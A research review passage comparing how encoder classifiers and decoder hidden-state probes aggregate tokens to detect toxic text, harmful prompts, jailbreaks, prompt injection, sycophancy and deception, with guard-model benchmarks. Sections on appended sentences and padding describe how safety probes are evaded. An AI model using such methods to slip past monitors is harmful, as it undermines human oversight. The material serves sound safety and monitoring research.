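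The benefit depends on how similar the training tasks are to the new one. In another experiment, which used learned attention over several layers, Du and colleagues left every task about whether one text implies another out of training, and accuracy on those tasks fell from 87.8% to 81.3%. An encoder fine-tuned on topics and film reviews may therefore still have a poor [CLS] vector for toxicity.

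Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT through [CLS] to judge grammatical acceptability. In the upper layers, probes for swapped words then improved by an average of 4.7 points on [CLS] but by only 1.5 on the mean of all tokens. In RoBERTa, the same kind of fine-tuning made [CLS] spread its attention over more tokens in the last three layers, while fine-tuning through the mean changed the attention much less. The improved [CLS] vectors still did not significantly outperform the mean from the original model, which suggests that fine-tuning had largely moved existing information to [CLS].

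Fine-tuning can also make information harder to recover. In RoBERTa's upper layers, fine-tuning on sentiment lowered the swapped-word probe's score by 7.2 points on [CLS] and 4.9 points on the mean of all tokens. A [CLS] vector that works well for one label may therefore not work well for others.

If fine-tuning already brings the relevant information to [CLS], more elaborate pooling should add little except when labelled data are scarce. *MaxPoolBERT* (Behrendt, Wagner and Harmeling, 2025) reports results that mostly fit this. Its method takes the maximum of each token's vectors over the last three layers, then adds an attention step in which [CLS] attends to all the resulting vectors. The average score on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, rose from 79.63 to 80.88. The score rose from 63.4 to 66.1 on a task with 2,500 training examples, but fell slightly on one with 393,000.

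More than a third of the total gain came from the smallest task, which has 634 training examples. Its score rose by 5.6 points, about one standard deviation across runs of ordinary BERT. Using a mean instead of the maximum gave similar results. None of the GLUE tasks concerns toxicity.

### Toxic and offensive text

Yu, Choi and Kim (2024), in *Don't be a Fool*, studied Korean insults that people misspell to evade filters, for instance by inserting a symbol or splitting a character into its component letters. The tokenizer may then break a familiar insult into fragments or replace it with a single "unknown" token. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and combined its [CLS] vectors from different layers, but did not average over the text's tokens. Their best method added the first layer's [CLS] vector to the last layer's. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

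| Words altered | Last layer | First plus last layer | Last layer, model pretrained on noisy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.64 | 79.21 | 79.64 |
| 30% | 75.19 | 77.02 | 77.17 |
| 60% | 67.96 | 71.21 | 71.33 |
| 90% | 62.44 | 65.49 | 66.96 |

Adding the first layer gave much of the benefit of pretraining on noisy text, but all three models still deteriorated badly. At the first layer, [CLS] has attended to the other tokens only once, so its vector is close to a weighted mix of their initial vectors. The gain may therefore come from information about individual word fragments that the last layer has lost.

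*TRANSFORMERRANKER* (Garbas, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) provides indirect evidence from frozen encoders. It presents a tool that estimates which pretrained model will do best after fine-tuning by measuring how well each model's frozen vectors separate the classes. The tool averages over tokens by default because some models never used [CLS] in pretraining, and the paper cites earlier work as showing that the mean is more effective. On offensive German tweets, the tool ranked a multilingual DeBERTa model first. After fine-tuning, this model scored 75.9, compared with 74.3 and 73.6 for two popular alternatives. The averaged vectors thus contained useful information about offensiveness, but the experiment did not compare them with [CLS] vectors.

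Encoders also supply labels for research on decoders. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), a RoBERTa classifier scores a decoder's replies, and replies that score at least 0.5 count as toxic. A linear probe then learns to predict these labels from the decoder's hidden states, averaged over the reply. A probe trained this way can also learn the classifier's mistakes.

The general results support only tentative predictions about toxicity. With a frozen encoder, averaging all tokens is a sensible default, especially for RoBERTa and short texts, but it could do no better than [CLS], or even worse, on a long comment with a single insult. With a fine-tuned encoder and plenty of labelled examples, the choice should matter little.

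### Encoder-based guard models

Recent guard models use several aggregation rules. Datta and Rajasekar (2025), in *JavelinGuard*, describe five designs for detecting jailbreaks (attempts to override a model's safety rules) and prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model processes). All five can use ModernBERT, a newer encoder that accepts up to 8,192 tokens:

- Sharanga averages the token vectors by default and applies a linear classifier.
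- Mahendra uses the [CLS] vector to decide how much weight each token gets, then classifies the weighted average.
- Vaishnava and Ashwina fine-tune the encoder, freeze it, and pass the [CLS] vector to an ensemble of decision trees.
- Raudra learns separate token weights for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Datta and Rajasekar found Raudra the most robust overall. However, Raudra's classifier and loss function also differ from Sharanga's, so the result does not show that its token weighting is better than averaging.

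Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, fine-tuned two encoders from the Ettin family, relatives of ModernBERT, to judge whether a chat model's reply is harmful. The paper does not report which token position or average the classifiers use. On data from new sources, the larger encoder, with 400 million parameters, missed 14.6% of harmful cases, compared with 65.8% for Meta's 12-billion-parameter LlamaGuard 4. But only 30% of the cases it flagged were harmful. The smaller encoder missed 42.2% of harmful cases, and 52% of the cases it flagged were harmful. In a speed test, it took a median of 3.6 milliseconds, compared with 718 for LlamaGuard 4. The error rates are hard to interpret because the labels in the accuracy test came from the original prompts, while the classifiers judged replies.

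### Why the comparison changes in a decoder

Fine-tuning can train a token's vector to encode a label only if attention can bring the necessary information to that token. Attention can do this at any position in an encoder, but not at the front of a decoder's input, where the causal mask makes the token's vector the same for every text. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) unintentionally shows this by adding a trainable [CLS] token to the start of the input of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. F1 was 0.301 on one dataset and 0.000 on the other, compared with 0.864 and 0.851 for the mean of all tokens. The paper attributes the low scores to the limited training budget, but the causal mask is enough to explain them.

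A probe on a chat model is an intermediate case. Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and this may affect the final prompt token, just before the reply, in a way similar to how fine-tuning affects [CLS]. The last token of a base model has not been shaped by such training.

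## Measurements of how well harmful and benign prompts separate in decoder models

On standard test sets, a linear probe on a decoder model usually separates harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC above 0.95. It does worse on prompts from new sources, and on harmful and benign prompts with similar wording.

### Twelve models from four families

Llorente-Saguer tested models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. The tests covered three versions from each family: a base model, an instruction-tuned chat model, and a copy of the chat model with its weights edited to remove the refusal direction. Comparing the three versions shows whether the separation depends on chat training or on the ability to refuse.

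For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts and chose a layer using another 50 of each. The test set contained 670 harmful prompts (370 from AdvBench, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests) and 750 benign ones (500 from Alpaca and 250 from XSTest). Prompts from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest appeared only in the test set.

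The main results use the maximum of each hidden-state dimension over all tokens, not the last token's hidden state. They use the raw prompt because base models have no chat template. A probe on the last token gives a substantially different direction.

The more accurate of the two main fitting methods starts from the difference of means and then adjusts w to maximise the average of

σ(w·(xᵢ − xⱼ))

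over all pairs of a harmful prompt i and a benign prompt j, where x is a prompt's combined vector. This is a smooth version of AUROC. The table gives AUROC, then TPR at 1% FPR.

| Family | Base | Chat | Chat, refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.987 / 0.836 | 0.988 / 0.834 | 0.981 / 0.718 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.987 / 0.840 | 0.979 / 0.794 | 0.974 / 0.754 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.980 / 0.819 | 0.988 / 0.857 | 0.991 / 0.894 |
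| Gemma-3 | 0.970 / 0.713 | 0.981 / 0.766 | 0.980 / 0.742 |

The averages are 0.982 and 0.797. Removing refusal changes AUROC by 0.001 to 0.007, although the paper's text gives the limit as 0.003. A model can therefore lose most of its tendency to refuse while its hidden states still separate harmful from benign prompts.

Harmful and benign prompts separate about as well in base models as in chat models, so most of the separation must come from pretraining. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) supports this with a different set of models, reporting AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944 for three base models and 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models built on them.

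### Strict thresholds and new sources

On average, the pairwise method beat the difference of means by 0.007 in AUROC but by 0.091 in TPR at 1% FPR, and the gap varied by model. For the Qwen2.5 chat model, the pairwise method raised AUROC from 0.975 to 0.988 and TPR from 0.654 to 0.834. Under the difference of means, many harmful prompts in Qwen2.5 scored in the same range as the highest-scoring benign prompts, which set the threshold. For the Llama-3.2 chat model, both methods gave a TPR of 0.857.

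The TPR estimates are also imprecise. For the Qwen2.5 model without refusal, the 95% interval around 0.718 runs from 0.455 to 0.840.

More than half of the harmful test prompts and two thirds of the benign ones come from the collections used for fitting, which helps the headline figures. Separating the sources gives these AUROCs, averaged over the 12 models:

| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest |
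|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

Even the lowest average was 0.961, but at a 1% false positive rate on Alpaca, the probes detected 87% of AdvBench prompts and only 60% of HarmBench prompts.

Surprisingly, HarmBench is easier to separate from the hard benign prompts of XSTest than from Alpaca. This may be because the harmful and benign prompts come from different authors and differ in form. XSTest also contains 200 unsafe prompts that match its safe ones in vocabulary, but Llorente-Saguer's test did not include them.

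*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* used both the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest. It averaged the hidden states of the last eight tokens and tested each probe on types of prompt that were absent from its training data. AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 across four base models. The same kind of probe scored 0.669 to 0.840 on OR-Bench, where the task was to separate toxic prompts from benign ones that sound harmful. Those base models have 7 to 32 billion parameters, so small size does not explain the lower scores.

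### Comparison with guard models

Llorente-Saguer also ran three guard models and Latent Guard, a probe from Zhao and colleagues, on the same test set. The last two columns give the range of TPR at 1% FPR across the three harmful sources.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR against Alpaca | TPR against XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.975–0.992 |
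| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.932 | 0.944–0.985 | 0.869–0.925 |
| Pairwise probe, 12-model average | 0.982 | 0.797 | 0.596–0.867 | 0.769–0.941 |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 0.576 | 0.491–0.757 | 0.310–0.605 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 0.304 | 0.800–0.954 | 0.145–0.305 |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 outperform the probe. ShieldGemma's low overall true positive rate is due to XSTest. When the benign class is Alpaca, ShieldGemma detects at least 80% of harmful prompts, more than the probe does on HarmBench and JailbreakBench.

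The guard models took 50 to 90 milliseconds per prompt, while the probe added about 4 milliseconds when a model was already processing the prompt. The probes also used much smaller models. On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 chat model, even the difference of means reached an AUROC of 0.995 and a TPR of 0.893, not far below Llama Guard 3.

Probes outperform guard models in some other comparisons, partly because they train on data like the test data. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, trained a linear probe for each of 12 policy areas, such as finance and social media, with 500 examples each. On Llama-3.2-3B, the probes had F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.99. The best guard model, Granite Guardian, scored 0.63 to 0.88, but it had no training examples from these areas.

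Khatri and colleagues likewise trained and tested their non-linear probe on different parts of the same dataset. On AEGIS 2.0 it scored 83.5%, ahead of WildGuard's 81.9% and Llama Guard 3's 77.3%. On BeaverTails it scored 82.7%, behind WildGuard's 84.4% and the 89.9% of BeaverDam, another guard model. The guard models' scores came from earlier papers. These results suggest that a probe can compete with guard models when it has labelled examples from the same source as the test data, but the probe wasn't tested on messages from an unfamiliar source.

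### Results from the last token

Studies of the last token find equally strong separation on data similar to the training data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic regressions on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones from the instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly. On held-out requests, AUROC was at least 0.998 at the last instruction token and 1.000 at the final prompt token. Length does not explain this, because AUROC was still at least 0.999 on 202 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with equal word counts.

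When both classes came from new collections, AUROC fell to 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary requests and 0.67 to 0.93 against harmless requests that look harmful. Cao and colleagues conclude that the near-perfect scores partly reflect differences between the original collections. Their test is harder than most of Llorente-Saguer's, which changed the harmful source but often kept Alpaca as the benign one.

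Liu, He and colleagues reported the often-quoted figure of 99% accuracy in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They took the last token's hidden state at every layer of seven chat models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their probes were small networks with 100 hidden units, so the figure doesn't directly measure linear separation.

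The training data also represented "harmful" narrowly, with 1,000 descriptions of explicit images set against 1,000 harmless descriptions of scenes at home. One example contrasts "three hot redheads" with three red-haired friends in a living room. A probe can separate the two sets by detecting sexual content, which is a different task from recognising a polite request for help with a crime.

Khatri and colleagues report an even higher score, an F1 of 99.1%, on the plain requests in WildJailbreak, both harmful and benign. They excluded the dataset's disguised requests because they wanted to classify what a prompt asks for rather than detect jailbreaks.

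### Which layer separates best

The middle and later layers usually separate harmful and benign prompts best, but many neighbouring layers do almost equally well. Ermellino and colleagues computed Fisher's discriminant at every layer, chose the layer with the highest AUROC on 100 validation examples, and trained a logistic regression there. To check the choice, they also trained one at each of the remaining layers. Here are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, where layer 0 is the vector before any attention step.

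| Test data | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 13 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education policy | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Prompt injection | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Social media policy | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| ToxiGen (implicit hate speech) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Ermellino and colleagues do not state which token they use. The near-chance scores at layer 0 suggest a single token near the end, since an average over tokens would already contain information about every word in the text. One attention step greatly improves the score on education policy, where vocabulary is probably a strong clue to the label. The AUROC on ToxiGen, whose hate speech mostly avoids slurs, rises more slowly and never passes 0.83.

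Liu and colleagues found the same sharp rise at the first layer of Qwen3-4B. How sharp the rise is may depend on how well individual words predict the label.

A probe on an early layer can also detect topic rather than harm. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe at layer 16 separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.643 for a probe at layer 8. The layer-8 probe separated two harmless collections from each other more accurately (0.866), so it mostly detected topic. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) places its last-token probes about two thirds of the way through three larger models, where it finds the distinction between harmful and benign prompts easiest to extract linearly.

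Llorente-Saguer found that AUROC varied little between layers in three of the four model families, staying above 0.92 from the early layers onward. But in Qwen2.5 it fell below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20 of 24. A direction fitted and scored on vectors scaled to length one stayed above 0.95 in the same layers, so they contained information that projecting the unscaled vectors did not recover.

Choosing a layer on familiar data can also lead to a worse choice. For the Qwen3.5 chat model, validation on AdvBench and Alpaca prompts led to the choice of layer 22, where the difference of means had a TPR of 0.642 on the full test set. In the same model, the TPR was 0.821 at layer 10, the layer chosen for the base model. With only 50 easy prompts per class, many layers probably score close to 1 in validation, which leaves little basis for choosing between them.

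No single layer was best for every kind of prompt in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. In Qwen3-4B, early layers detected harmful prompts that opened with a fictional framing, while the final layers mostly missed them. Their detector therefore combines several layers. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also combines information from linear probes at many layers, and reports better results than guard models that use only the last layer.

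### How chat training moves the direction

To test whether a direction still works after chat training, Llorente-Saguer applied each base model's difference of means to the chat model built on it. In Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Llama-3.2, the base and chat directions were 17° to 39° apart, and using the base direction lowered AUROC by at most 0.010. In Gemma-3 they were 73° apart, and using the base direction lowered AUROC from 0.979 to 0.922 and TPR at 1% FPR from 0.751 to 0.175. A direction fitted on the Gemma-3 chat model itself worked well, so chat training had changed the direction that separates harmful from benign prompts but had not removed the separation.

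*Linear Probes Transfer* found that the direction separating harmful from benign prompts rotated by 17° to 35° in eight models trained further from four base models. Four were chat models and four were distilled, meaning they were trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. When the base models' probes were applied to these eight models, their AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts in the distilled models.

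A simple model shows how much an angle should matter. Suppose the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the class averages are d′ spreads apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the hidden states of each class form a round cloud, using a direction that is off by an angle θ multiplies d′ by cos θ. For the distilled models, this predicts that the old probe keeps 82% to 86% of the separation, and it actually kept 88% to 98%.

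The same formula gives a d′ of about 2.9 for the Gemma-3 chat model's own direction. Since cos 73° is 0.29, the formula predicts an AUROC of only about 0.72 for the base direction, but Llorente-Saguer measured 0.922. The hidden states within the classes are evidently not spread equally in all directions, and a large angle alone does not show that a probe has stopped working. Angles between unscaled hidden states can depend heavily on a few entries with very large values, a problem that *Linear Probes Transfer* avoids by rescaling. The fall in TPR is a better reason than the angle to refit a probe after chat training.

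### One direction or several

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained separate linear probes for 55 subcategories of harm, including weapons, employment scams and racial hate. Each probe used ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones from Alpaca. The probes took as input the output of the attention step in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using all tokens rather than only the last. Their average accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.89 for probes on the residual stream.

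Shah and colleagues then tested the probes on 100 HarmBench prompts and 100 school mathematics problems, using the highest of the 55 scores for each prompt. Mean accuracy fell to 0.65, and to 0.60 on the residual stream. Guessing would give 0.50. Most of the errors were harmful prompts that the probes classified as safe, especially in the earliest and latest layers. With so few training prompts, the probes may have learned features of those prompts' wording.

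The 55 directions were also very similar. To measure this, Shah and colleagues placed the weight vectors in a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much of the vectors' total size lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest m for which

(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

It was 1 at every layer except one. If the vectors all had the same length and every pair were separated by the same angle, that angle would have to be at most about 18°.

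The shared direction may not represent harm in general. All 55 probes contrast one collection of harmful questions with Alpaca, so the direction may reflect some other difference between those two sources. When Shah and colleagues listed the ten highest-scoring words for the weapons and data-theft probes, nine appeared on both lists, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman".

Two experiments seem to conflict on how many directions carry the harm signal. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's weight vector from the hidden states and trained a new probe, which was still highly accurate. Llorente-Saguer removed the difference of means in the four chat models and refitted, and the average AUROC dropped to 0.598. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the signal is concentrated in one direction.

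The arithmetic explains much of this disagreement. Removing the difference-of-means direction gives both classes the same average hidden state in the fitting data, so no direction can separate their average scores. Suppose every harmful prompt has the hidden state (1, 1) and every benign prompt has (0, 0), so either entry is enough to classify them. Removing the direction from (0, 0) to (1, 1) moves every prompt to (0, 0), which destroys the information in both entries. A low score after this removal is therefore compatible with any number of separate features. A trained probe's weight vector usually differs from the difference of means, so removing it can leave information that a new probe can use.

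### Available information and used information

A high score on held-out prompts shows that a weighted sum of a model's hidden state can recover the label on similar prompts, but not whether the model uses this information. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned their chat models on ordinary harmless data, producing 138 new versions, many of which refused far less often. One version of Ministral-8B complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The original probes still had an AUROC of at least 0.9987 at the last instruction token in every version.

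Testing for use requires changing the hidden state and observing what the model does. Ermellino and colleagues describe their intervention as causal, but they return the edited hidden state to the probe rather than the model. They subtract α times the probe's own direction, scaled to length one, which changes the score from s to

s′ = s − α‖w‖

A large enough α must therefore turn any "unsafe" verdict into "safe", whatever the model does with that direction.

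A high score does not prove that a direction tracks harmfulness. In Llorente-Saguer's test set, a randomly chosen direction separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.74, depending on the model and after choosing the more favourable sign. Harmful and benign prompts from different collections evidently differ in many ways. Length may be one that matters, because the maximum across tokens in each dimension tends to rise as a prompt gets longer. The fitted directions do far better than random ones, but their scores can also reflect any difference between the collections.

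## Experiments that change only the token or aggregation rule

When researchers keep the model and data fixed and change only how they combine tokens, the best rule depends on the text and the label. Using the last token works best on short texts that end with the decisive evidence or with a fixed template marker. Averaging across tokens tends to work better on long replies and on labels that depend on a whole conversation.

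### The results side by side

Few of these experiments use exactly the same label. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) audited detectors that classify whether a described case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. HERALD, the detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, flags harmful prompts. A conversation is high-stakes if the model's answer could have serious consequences, and a reply is sycophantic if it agrees with a user's false claim. Hazenoot and colleagues classified sentences from company reports and news articles by topic.

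In the table, only figures in the same row are comparable. A dash means that there is no figure for that rule.

| Study | Model | Text | Target | Metric | Last token | Mean | Maximum | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadhu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Rule and case, at most 512 tokens | Broken rule | AUROC | 0.952 | 0.853 (all tokens), 0.932 (response only) | 0.885 | – |
| *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* | Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt | Harmful prompt | F1 | 86.3 | 84.1 | – | First token 80.6 |
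| *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* | Mistral-7B | Prompt | Harmful prompt | F1 | 86.3 | 83.7 | – | First token 79.3 |
| *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* | OLMo2-7B | Prompt | Harmful prompt | F1 | 89.3 | 87.2 | – | First token 82.4 |
| Llorente-Saguer | Four chat models, 0.5B–1B | Raw prompt | Harmful prompt | TPR at 1% FPR | 0.693 | – | 0.813 | – |
| Llorente-Saguer | The same four | Prompt in chat template | Harmful prompt | TPR at 1% FPR | 0.908 | – | – | – |
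| *When Do Model Internals Help?* | Qwen2.5-32B | Prompt and complete reply | Harmful reply | AUROC | 0.972 | 0.982 | – | Rolling 0.971, attention 0.965 |
| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* | Llama-3.1-8B | Conversation from a new source | High stakes | AUROC | 0.687 | 0.774 | – | Attention 0.755 |
| Hazenoot and colleagues | Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | Single sentence | Topic | Accuracy of the best probe | 0.951 (environmental) | – | 0.922 (social), 0.864 (governance) | – |

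### Where the evidence lies in the text

The last token has its largest advantage in the compliance audit, where Sadhu and colleagues used a difference of means on cases from 20 areas of regulation. Averaging over all tokens instead of using the last one lowered AUROC by 0.099, and the loss was statistically significant in 15 of the 20 areas. Averaging over only the response tokens lowered it by 0.020, so roughly four fifths of the loss came from including the other tokens. No text exceeded 512 tokens, so long texts did not cause the loss.

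The last-token probe did well because the text ended with the description of the case. When Sadhu and colleagues reordered the text to end with the rule instead, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.668, far below the 0.853 achieved with the mean over all tokens in the original order.

Sycophancy is an even clearer example of evidence appearing at the end of a text. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours*, a supposed professor states a belief, such as which country a city is in, and the reply either repeats it or corrects it. The two replies are usually identical up to the last content word, so averaging mixes that word with a dozen uninformative tokens. On arithmetic claims, which were absent from training, the difference-of-means probe on the last token had the highest AUROC, at 0.879, and the two probes that averaged over tokens had the lowest. Learned attention remained competitive,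 and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the word that echoed the user's belief.

Dependence on the end of the text is a weakness if someone can add to it. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* tested this by appending harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts:

| Harmless tokens added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, all layers (F1) | 86.3 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 83.7 | 81.5 |
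| Last token, highest layer score (F1) | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 83.8 |

The paper calls the method in the lower row max-pooling and recommends using it against long suffixes. But the method takes the maximum over layers at the last token, so the results don't show how a maximum over tokens would perform.

In the compliance audit, a single added sentence had a much larger effect than HERALD's neutral padding. When Sadhu and colleagues appended a sentence that sounded compliant, the probe missed 72.4% of the violations it had previously caught. The same sentence changed only 3.4% of the verdicts of a classifier based on word counts. Putting a sentence with the opposite verdict at the start of the text had almost no effect on the probe. The content of the added text probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, because a sentence about compliance bears directly on the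 label.

Text length may also matter. In another experiment by Sadhu and colleagues, a 13-token suffix moved the probe's score by only 0.10 on replies of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 2.2 on the short case descriptions. This does not establish that last-token probes are safer on long texts, because the task was different, the probe's AUROC on the replies was only about 0.62, and truncation had removed the suffix from 19% of the replies.

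### What HERALD's first-token result can mean

HERALD is more elaborate than a single linear probe. At every layer, it fits Fisher's discriminant to one token's hidden states and computes a score. It then summarises the scores in seven numbers, including the final score, how steadily the scores rise, and the layer at which they first pass a threshold. A small network classifies the prompt from these numbers. The token comparison changes only the source of the hidden states. The last token beats the mean by 2.1 to 2.6 points and the first token by 5.7 to 7.0 points on the three models.

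The gap to the first token is surprisingly small, because a marker that opens every prompt gives a probe nothing to tell them apart by. Llama models normally place such a marker before raw text too. If a detector that uses this position flags every prompt, and a share p of the prompts is harmful, then

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In the WildGuard test data that Sadhu and colleagues used, 43.7% of the prompts are harmful, so a classifier that labeled every prompt harmful would get an F1 of 61. HERALD's first-token score is 80.6.

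A different mix of test data does not close the gap. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes its ablations as results on WildGuardMix, but the last-token figures match its averages over eight test sets. The audit by Sadhu and colleagues gives the share of harmful prompts in three of the other sets, and XSTest has 200 harmful prompts out of 450. Even if flagging everything scored 100 on the three remaining sets, it would average only about 70.5. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* also says it uses macro-averaged F1. If that means averaging the F1 scores of the harmful and benign classes, giving every prompt the same verdict can't score above 50 on any set that contains both.

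The 80.6 therefore can't come from a fixed first token. "First token" may mean the first word of the user's message, in which case the score measures how differently harmful and harmless prompts begin. The score could also come from an error in extracting the hidden states. The paper's explanation, that the first token "captures only initial context", isn't enough to determine which is correct.

In a control from the same paper, HERALD scored 77.2 on the Llama model with random directions in place of the fitted ones, still applied to the last token. With the fitted directions, it scored only 3.4 points above that control using the first token, compared with 6.9 using the mean and 9.1 using the last token. The comparison between the last token and the mean is still informative, but the first-token score is not evidence that a decoder's first position can represent a prompt.

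### Why a fixed closing token helps

The choice between raw text and a chat template can matter more than the choice of token or aggregation rule. Llorente-Saguer compared the two input formats on four chat models, refitting the direction and choosing the layer separately each time. The results are true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model | Last token, raw | Maximum, raw | Last token, chat template |
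|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.755 | 0.834 | 0.896 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.557 | 0.794 | 0.858 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.745 | 0.857 | 0.960 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.717 | 0.766 | 0.919 |
| Average | 0.693 | 0.813 | 0.908 |

The order is the same in every model: the last raw token is worst, the maximum is better, and the last token of the chat template is best. But the best and second-best columns differ in both template and rule. The average AUROCs cover all four combinations:

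| Rule | Raw prompt | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| Maximum | 0.984 | 0.990 |

The chat template raises AUROC by 0.021 for the last token but by only 0.006 for the maximum, which almost eliminates the maximum's lead on raw prompts. A study that tests only raw prompts could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that uses the template.

One likely reason is that a hidden state contains information about its own token as well as the earlier text. As a rough approximation, the score at the last position is

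s ≈ A(closing token) + B(rest of the text)

Across raw prompts, A varies with the last word, which might be "process" in one prompt and "neighbour" in another, and this variation may have little to do with harm. A template ends every prompt with the same marker, so A is constant and the threshold can account for it.

We can use the normal model from the previous section to estimate roughly how large this effect is. Under that model, the two last-token AUROCs correspond to class averages about 2.70 standard deviations apart (d′) for raw prompts and 3.47 for templated ones. If the template removes only the variation in A and leaves the distance between the class averages unchanged, the closing word would account for about 40% of the variance within each class of raw prompts.

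The same model also shows why such a small rise in AUROC catches so many more harmful prompts. It predicts

TPR at 1% FPR = Φ(d′ − 2.33)

which is about 0.65 for raw prompts and 0.87 for templated ones. The measured values are 0.693 and 0.908.

A constant token probably does not fully explain the result. The final marker comes just before the model answers or refuses, and the template adds positions after the user's last word that can attend to the completed request. The experiment does not separate these effects. Adding the same neutral word to the end of every raw prompt could separate them, because it would fix the closing token without opening the assistant's turn.

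The benefit may not extend to every task. Sadhu and colleagues presented their cases with a reworded instruction, a very short instruction, or the model's chat template, and AUROC stayed at 0.947 ± 0.008.

Fitting on the last token also gives a different direction from fitting on the maximum, even when both use templated prompts. In Llorente-Saguer's four models, the two directions were 73° apart on average. However, the direction fitted for the maximum had an AUROC of 0.983 on last-token states, and the last-token direction had 0.940 on the maximum's vectors. A direction fitted for one rule can therefore rank prompts well under another, but a fair comparison of the rules needs a direction fitted for each.

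### Labels that depend on a whole conversation

The last token does worst on high-stakes conversations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* trained probes on single synthetic messages and tested them on 2,984 real multi-turn conversations. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.774 with mean aggregation, 0.755 with learned attention, and about 0.69 with the last token. A difference-of-means probe scored 0.737 with mean aggregation and about 0.69 with the last token.

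McKenzie and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model. Learned attention, softmax weighting and the mean did best across six test sets, with only small differences between them, while the last token "consistently performs poorly". They attribute this to the stakes often depending on context from throughout the conversation. For example, a user may mention a medical condition early on and finish with an ordinary question about lunch.

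The maximum and the maximum of rolling means nearly matched the best rules on one set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that particular words may determine the stakes in these dialogues. The test set has only 86 examples, so the result is weak evidence about medical text in general.

Some of the last token's disadvantage may come from leaving out the template tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* left them out of its high-stakes data because they were identical in both classes, made up 53% of the tokens in a training text, and diluted the mean. This helped the mean, but it left the last-token probe with a different closing word in each text, which was the condition that gave the weakest results in Llorente-Saguer's comparison. McKenzie and colleagues kept the template tokens and still got poor results from the last token, so the missing template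 can't be the whole explanation.

Both studies also chose the layer using a probe that averaged over tokens, which favours the mean if the last token works best at another layer. Testing only one fitting method can also make the last token look much worse than it needs to. For deception, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* reports AUROCs on two new test sets combined. Logistic regression scored 0.722 with the mean and 0.571 with the last token, but a difference of means on the last token scored 0.696.

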